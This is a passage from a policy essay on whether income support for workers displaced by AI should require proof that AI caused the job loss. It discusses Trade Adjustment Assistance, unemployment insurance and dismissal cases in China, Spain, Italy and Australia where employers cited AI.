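| No test of cause | 10,000 | 0 | 9,000 | $60 million |

The best argument for a test is in the last column. With a fixed budget of $15 million, the state could give everyone $1,500, which might not cover a month's rent and food, or give $6,000 to the people on the list. Democracy Journal's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* makes a related argument against spending the revenue from AI on equal payments to all, "regardless of need, circumstance", because some of the harm would then go unremedied. This argument supports choosing recipients carefully, but need is one of the criteria, and a program can check need without knowing why someone lost her job.

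Another argument is based on fairness. If society as a whole gains from AI, the people who lose their jobs to it are harmed by a change that benefits everyone else, and society arguably owes them something it doesn't owe a person whose employer was badly run. Kennedy made this argument about trade. It is more persuasive when the government itself causes the change, as it does by signing a trade agreement, than when companies adopt AI mostly on their own, though a government that subsidizes AI or decides not to regulate it is partly responsible too.

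Supporters of a test can also argue that some causes of job loss do more lasting damage. A worker whose skills have lost their value everywhere is worse off than one whose employer went bankrupt in a growing industry. Leibenluft accepts that trade hurt some people and places more than other job losses did. But as economists at the New York Fed put it, displacement is often severe "regardless of the source", especially for people who spent many years building skills specific to one job. If the concern is the size of the loss, wage insurance measures it more directly than a ruling on cause does.

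Paying people who lost work for other reasons is less of a problem than opponents of loose tests often assume. The 1,800 people whom the occupation list would wrongly include are also out of work, and few would call help for them wasted. Leibenluft thinks TAA's designers tried far too hard to keep the wrong workers out, and advises policymakers to be "over-inclusive" about AI. Critics of TAA feared that it would pay people whom trade hadn't harmed and lead to a larger welfare state. They were right that a program with a loose test tends to grow, but whether that is a fault depends on whether one wants a larger welfare state.

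Strict tests also take money and time, which the table leaves out. If 5,000 people applied and each investigation cost $400, as in the earlier estimate for the pilot, the state would spend $2 million on investigations to hand out $1.5 million. Certifying whole groups, as TAA did, would be much cheaper per person but would still take time, and long unemployment can reduce a person's earnings and damage their health for years.

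A refusal can also cause resentment. The political scientist Yotam Margalit found that in the 2004 election, job losses due to foreign competition turned voters against the governing party more than other job losses did. The effect was larger where the government had denied a larger share of TAA applicants. An official ruling that a worker's job loss doesn't count may cause more resentment than a program that doesn't consider the cause.

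A program that does not test the cause of job loss treats people in equal need equally. It would give the same aid to Joe, the developer sleeping in his car, and Ana, who is as badly off because her warehouse closed. A program only for workers displaced by AI might give Joe $6,000 and Ana nothing. Leibenluft finds it perverse to give far more to someone who lost a well-paid job to AI than to a low-wage worker who lost hers for an unrelated reason. That outcome is quite likely, since many of the occupations most exposed to AI pay well.

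The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* adds that nobody knows which workers AI will hurt. It argues that a program for beginners would be little use if mid-career workers turned out to need help, so it recommends better unemployment insurance rather than "Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders". The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* likewise calls for reducing the harm of losing a job "for any reason". President Richard Nixon took a similar approach in 1973, when he proposed to phase out Trade Adjustment Assistance in return for better unemployment benefits for all workers, but Congress expanded the program instead.

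*Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes letting workers choose between the state's unemployment fund and one run by a union or a worker center. Under such a law, a worker center like What We Will could use payroll contributions and federal subsidies to pay benefits to members who lost their jobs for any reason. It would no longer need to persuade AI companies that their products caused the job losses.

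For basic income support after a layoff, the case against testing the cause of job loss seems stronger to most of these writers, and TAA's record supports them. The opposing argument is that ordinary unemployment insurance is too weak to rely on. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* argues that a system designed in 1935 can't cope with sudden displacement by AI and that lawmakers should modernize it before mass layoffs begin. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* points to low payments, short time limits and applications so complicated that eligible people give up.

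Unemployment insurance usually excludes freelance copywriters and first-time job seekers, so dropping the question about AI would also not help most of them unless lawmakers changed the eligibility rules too, for instance by adding an allowance like Wyden's. The AI Dividend can already pay both groups because its organizers don't require a former employer or a record of contributions.

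## When courts and tribunals examined an AI replacement

In many countries, an employer can dismiss a worker only for a reason the law accepts, and has to prove that reason if the worker sues. Some employers have given AI as the reason, so in a few cases judges or arbitrators have examined what AI did to one person's job. The worker in such a case often gains by denying that AI took her work, whereas an applicant for aid wants to show that it did.

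When the employer and the worker agree that AI was the reason for the dismissal, the court only has to decide whether replacement by AI is a lawful ground. This was the situation in three Chinese cases. In the cases from Spain, Italy and Australia, the two sides also disagreed about the facts.

### Chinese cases in which nobody disputed the cause

A worker named Liu collected map data by hand for a company in Beijing from July 2009. In early 2024 the company switched to automated collection with AI and closed his department, and late that year it dismissed him. It relied on a clause that lets an employer end a contract if a major change in "objective circumstances" has made the contract impossible to carry out. An arbitration panel ruled the dismissal unlawful and two courts agreed, according to Taylor Wessing (2026), an international law firm. They reasoned that the clause covers only changes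 the employer could neither foresee nor control, whereas this company had chosen to adopt AI. The company also couldn't show that it had tried to agree on a new role with Liu. It had to pay him compensation for unlawful dismissal, which is double the normal severance.

The second case comes from Hangzhou. Zhou joined a technology company in November 2022 as a quality assurance supervisor, checking the output of AI models for 25,000 yuan (about $3,640) a month. AI models later took over this work, according to EHangzhou's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026). The company offered him a lower position at 15,000 yuan a month, and when he refused, it dismissed him with an offer of 311,695 yuan. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court found that the lower position was not a reasonable alternative and that the company had not shown that the contract was impossible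 to perform. China Daily reported that the court ordered the company to pay him more than 260,000 yuan, apparently on top of the original offer.

A Guangzhou court reached the same result for a graphic designer named Wei, whose employer had paid him 41,000 yuan in severance after AI took over his work. The company had to pay him another 35,000 yuan, about $5,200, according to Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026).

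The published accounts don't mention any of the three men denying that AI was doing his old job. The courts therefore didn't need to test the claim, and their rulings are only as reliable on this point as the employers were. The employers were probably right, since the workers knew the jobs well and could have objected.

The headline of Swezey's *Chinese court rules firms can't lay off workers on AI grounds* (2026) is too broad. Taylor Wessing notes that another article of the same law allows redundancies after major technological innovation, and that an employer and a worker can always agree to end a contract. The rulings closed off one legal shortcut to dismissal. They also give Chinese employers a reason to stop mentioning AI, so later cases may contain less evidence about it. Zhou's company had already described his dismissal as restructuring.

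The cases also do not show how often workers win, because officials chose to publicize them. The Hangzhou ruling is specially designated as a model for other courts, according to The Star's *Fired over AI, vindicated by court* (2026). Eli Friedman, who studies labor at Cornell University, told Michigan Public that the Chinese state lacks the capacity and the interest to enforce its labor laws rigorously.

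### Spanish employers who could not prove it

The first Spanish case, which predates ChatGPT, involved an accounts clerk who had worked for Lopesan Hotel Management in Gran Canaria since 2006. In December 2018 the company bought a license for Jidoka, a program that automates repetitive office tasks, and in March 2019 it dismissed her. The company wrote in its dismissal letter that the program had taken over 70 percent of two of her tasks, chasing unpaid bills and matching payments to invoices. The program cost €12,900 a year, compared with €28,412 for the clerk, and it ran at night and on weekends.

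In *SJSO 4141/2019* (2019), a judge at the Juzgado de lo Social Nº 10 de Las Palmas de Gran Canaria, a labor court, ruled the dismissal unfair. He accepted that the company was using the program but not that it had taken away the clerk's work. When she was dismissed, the company had given the program only seven of its roughly 500 clients. Witnesses agreed that these were the biggest clients and created the most work, but the company had no proof of how much of her time they took up. The dismissal letter claimed that chasing a client's bills now took 55 seconds instead of 15 minutes, a figure from a slide presentation by the consulting firm Deloitte.

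Better evidence existed, but the company did not produce it. Its accounting system logged the time staff spent on each task, and the clerk had estimated her own hours for Deloitte in 2018. The judge wrote that nobody could check the company's figure of 70 percent, and that the true share might be 50 percent, 40 percent or even 1.4 percent, which is seven clients out of 500.

The company had also cited forecasts of a poor year for tourism. The judge replied that a dismissal must have a present cause, not a predicted one. By the same reasoning, a Spanish employer couldn't justify dismissing someone by saying it expects AI to do her job next year.

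He also argued that automation can't justify this kind of dismissal at all if its only purpose is to cut costs and compete better. *Robotization/automation and objective dismissal for technical reasons (Art. 52 c ET)* (2020), a critique in a Spanish labor law journal, calls this a "clearly restrictive interpretation" because it would allow such dismissals only at companies in difficulty. The criticism seems fair, since the judge acknowledged that Spain's parliament had removed the requirement of necessity from the law in 2012. But the clerk would have won without this argument, because the company hadn't proved its facts. The company had to take her back or pay her €28,305, minus the severance it had already paid.

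In July 2026 a court in Bilbao found that GHI Hornos Industriales, which makes industrial furnaces, had used AI as a pretext for dismissing a draftsman on October 31, 2025. The dismissal letter cited falling orders and a new method that puts all the details of a part into a 3D model, so nobody has to draw separate plans. The company claimed the software did his work in less than half the time. Three licenses cost €4,725 a year, while he earned €29,871.

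The letter's specificity would normally make the employer's account more credible, but other employees testified that they hardly used the software and had only run pilot tests with it, according to *Sentencia 252/2026* (2026), by the Tribunal de Instancia de Bilbao. The technical report documenting its use dated from June 2026, months after the dismissal. Internal documents from August 2025 showed that the company wanted to get rid of certain workers because of their "characteristics and attitudes". The court ruled the dismissal unfair.

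Beltran (2026) writes in *Inteligencia artificial y reestructuraciones de plantilla* that it is too early to tell whether many such cases will follow in Spain. Guang Li, a lawyer at Taylor Wessing, told Michigan Public that colleagues in Germany, the Netherlands, France and the UK were seeing more such cases.

### Companies that were already in trouble

Employers have won when they could prove they were losing money. A Spanish translation company dismissed an employee after 17 years in May 2024, citing falling sales, losses and the spread of machine translation and AI. The employee argued that the official accounts showed a profit. The High Court of Castile and León rejected this argument in September 2025 and upheld the dismissal, according to L&E Global's *Spain* (2026).

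In this case, AI affected the employee's job through the wider translation market. The court linked the company's falling revenue to changes in that market, and didn't need to find that software had taken over the employee's own tasks. The employee would probably have kept the job if nobody had adopted machine translation or AI, but the ruling doesn't separate the effect of recent AI from that of older translation software.

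A Rome court heard a case with a more complicated mix of causes. A cybersecurity company had dismissed a junior graphic designer in May 2023, and she claimed its reorganization was a pretext because others were still doing her work. Under Italian law, the company had to prove that it had a genuine business need, that there was a precise causal link between that need and the dismissal, and that it had no other suitable position for her.

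The company proved the business need with records unrelated to AI. Its landlord had evicted it for unpaid rent, it had entered a formal crisis procedure, and many other employees had left or lost their jobs. Her team leader testified that he had taken over more and more of her tasks using AI tools that saved time and money, and that he started using them because the company was shrinking. Some of the company's products also stopped getting new graphics.

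In Tribunale di Roma (2025), the judge upheld a junior designer's dismissal. Bellini and Nigro (2026), in *Ammesso l’impiego di sistemi di IA nella riorganizzazione aziendale*, a commentary on the case, write that AI absorbed part of her work. AI was therefore at most a contributing cause of the dismissal. The company couldn't pay its rent and would probably have let her go anyway. She found a permanent design job in February 2024, nine months after the dismissal, which suggests that AI had not made her skills worthless.

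### Commonwealth Bank and the missing fall in calls

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The bank claimed that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*. Its staff told their union that calls were increasing and the bank was offering overtime and having team leaders answer phones. According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, the bank would not be open about its call volumes, so the union took it to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

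The bank reversed its decision in August, four days before another hearing was due, so the dispute over these jobs ended without a ruling. According to Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*, the bank said that it had not considered everything relevant and that "this error meant the roles were not redundant". It apologized to the 45 employees and let them choose to keep their jobs, move within the bank or leave with a payment.

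The bank's figure may still have been correct. Suppose customers made 50,000 calls a week before the bot and 53,000 afterwards. If the bot handled 2,000 of them, agents had to answer 51,000, more than before. The bot would have spared agents 2,000 calls a week without making any of them unnecessary. According to the union, managers admitted they had not properly considered that the increase in calls would last for months.

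If the bank had gone ahead, the 45 agents might have lost their jobs because of AI even though it couldn't replace them. The bank would have dismissed them because it overestimated the bot's effect. The union disagrees and calls AI a cover for cutting costs. If the union is right, the bank might have found another reason to dismiss them. The bank's admission that it needed the 45 roles doesn't show why it wanted to cut them.

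### A worker can win in court without having lost work to AI

These tribunals decided whether a dismissal was lawful, which is a different question from whether AI displaced the worker.

| Worker | Dismissal lawful? | Did AI or automation cost the worker the job? |
|---|---|---|
| Liu, Zhou and Wei, China | No | Yes, according to their employers |
| Accounts clerk, Las Palmas | No | Possibly, but the employer couldn't prove it |
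| Draftsman, Bilbao | No | Probably not |
| Translation company employee, Spain | Yes | Probably, because customers left |
| Graphic designer, Rome | Yes | Probably not, though AI took over some tasks |

An aid program that treated winning in court as proof of displacement would accept the draftsman and reject the translation company's employee, and both decisions would probably be wrong.

The outcome can also depend on who has the burden of proof. The accounts clerk won partly because her employer failed to produce its time logs. If she had applied to a program that required her to prove that software took her job, the missing logs would have counted against her. An assessor might well have believed her without them, because her department shrank from nine people to six around the time the software arrived.

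### Why US dismissals leave less evidence

Most American workers have no similar way to make an employer explain a dismissal. Under at-will employment, the rule in every state except Montana, an employer can generally dismiss someone for any reason or none, except an illegal reason such as race. In Ohio, for example, GHI could have dismissed the draftsman because it disliked his attitude. It wouldn't have needed to blame AI, and he would have had no ordinary claim for unfair dismissal that he could use to get the internal documents.

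Union members have more protection. Their contracts often require a good reason for dismissal, and US employers generally have to give unions the information they need to enforce a contract. A union at an American bank might therefore be able to get the kind of call volume data the Australian union sought. But most private-sector workers, including most software developers, have no union, and freelancers have only the protections in their contracts.

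AI can also come up in a discrimination lawsuit. If a 58-year-old copywriter sues for age discrimination after being dismissed, her employer has to give a lawful reason for the dismissal, and might say that a chatbot now does her work. Her lawyers could then demand records to test that claim. But the court would be deciding whether age was the real reason, and if it was not, the court would not need to determine whether she lost her job because of the chatbot or a fall in sales. Many workers never sue, because employers commonly offer severance pay only to those who give up the right to do so.

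### Which records a small program could get

The useful records in these cases were mostly routine ones that employers already kept.

| Record | What it could settle | Could a small program get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Call volumes | Whether agents had less work | Only if the employer or a union shares them |
| Overtime | Whether the team was short of staff | Often, from the applicant's pay slips |
| Date the software came into use | Whether it was working before the dismissal | Sometimes, from announcements or colleagues |
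| Time logs for each task | How much of the job the software took over | Rarely |
| Later hiring | Whether the employer still needed the work done | Partly, from job advertisements |
| Internal plans for the layoff | The employer's actual motive | Almost never without a lawsuit |

Overtime is probably the most underrated of these. Suppose a call-center agent says a voicebot replaced her, but her last three pay slips show ten hours of overtime a week. Her team evidently still had plenty of calls to answer just before the layoff, so the bot had probably not taken over most of the work. Her employer might still have dismissed her because of the bot, as the Commonwealth Bank nearly did with its agents, but the assessor would know to ask what happened to the calls after she left.

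Dates are also easy to check and hard to dispute. In Bilbao, a report from June 2026 could not show that the software was in proper use the previous October. An assessor could ask an applicant's former colleagues when they first used a tool for real work rather than testing. If two colleagues independently named the same month, that would be fairly strong evidence.

Italian courts can infer that an employer had no other position for a worker if every job was full and it hired nobody for a reasonable period afterwards. For an assessor, a lack of job advertisements would not by itself show that AI had displaced the applicant, because a lack of hiring is just as common at a failing company as at one that has automated the work. An advertisement for the applicant's old job would be more informative, since it would suggest that the employer still needs a person to do it.

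Some states, including California, give former employees the right to see their own personnel files. A file could contain a performance review that supports or undermines the official reason for a dismissal. It is unlikely to contain the voicebot's call logs or the layoff plan, because those concern the business rather than one employee.

A program could also ask whether an applicant has a court case or union grievance that has already produced documents, though it couldn't reasonably wait for the case or grievance to be decided. The Las Palmas clerk got a ruling six months after her dismissal and the Bilbao draftsman after eight months, but the designer in Rome waited two and a half years. A 12-month stipend that started on the day she lost her job would have ended a year and a half before her ruling.
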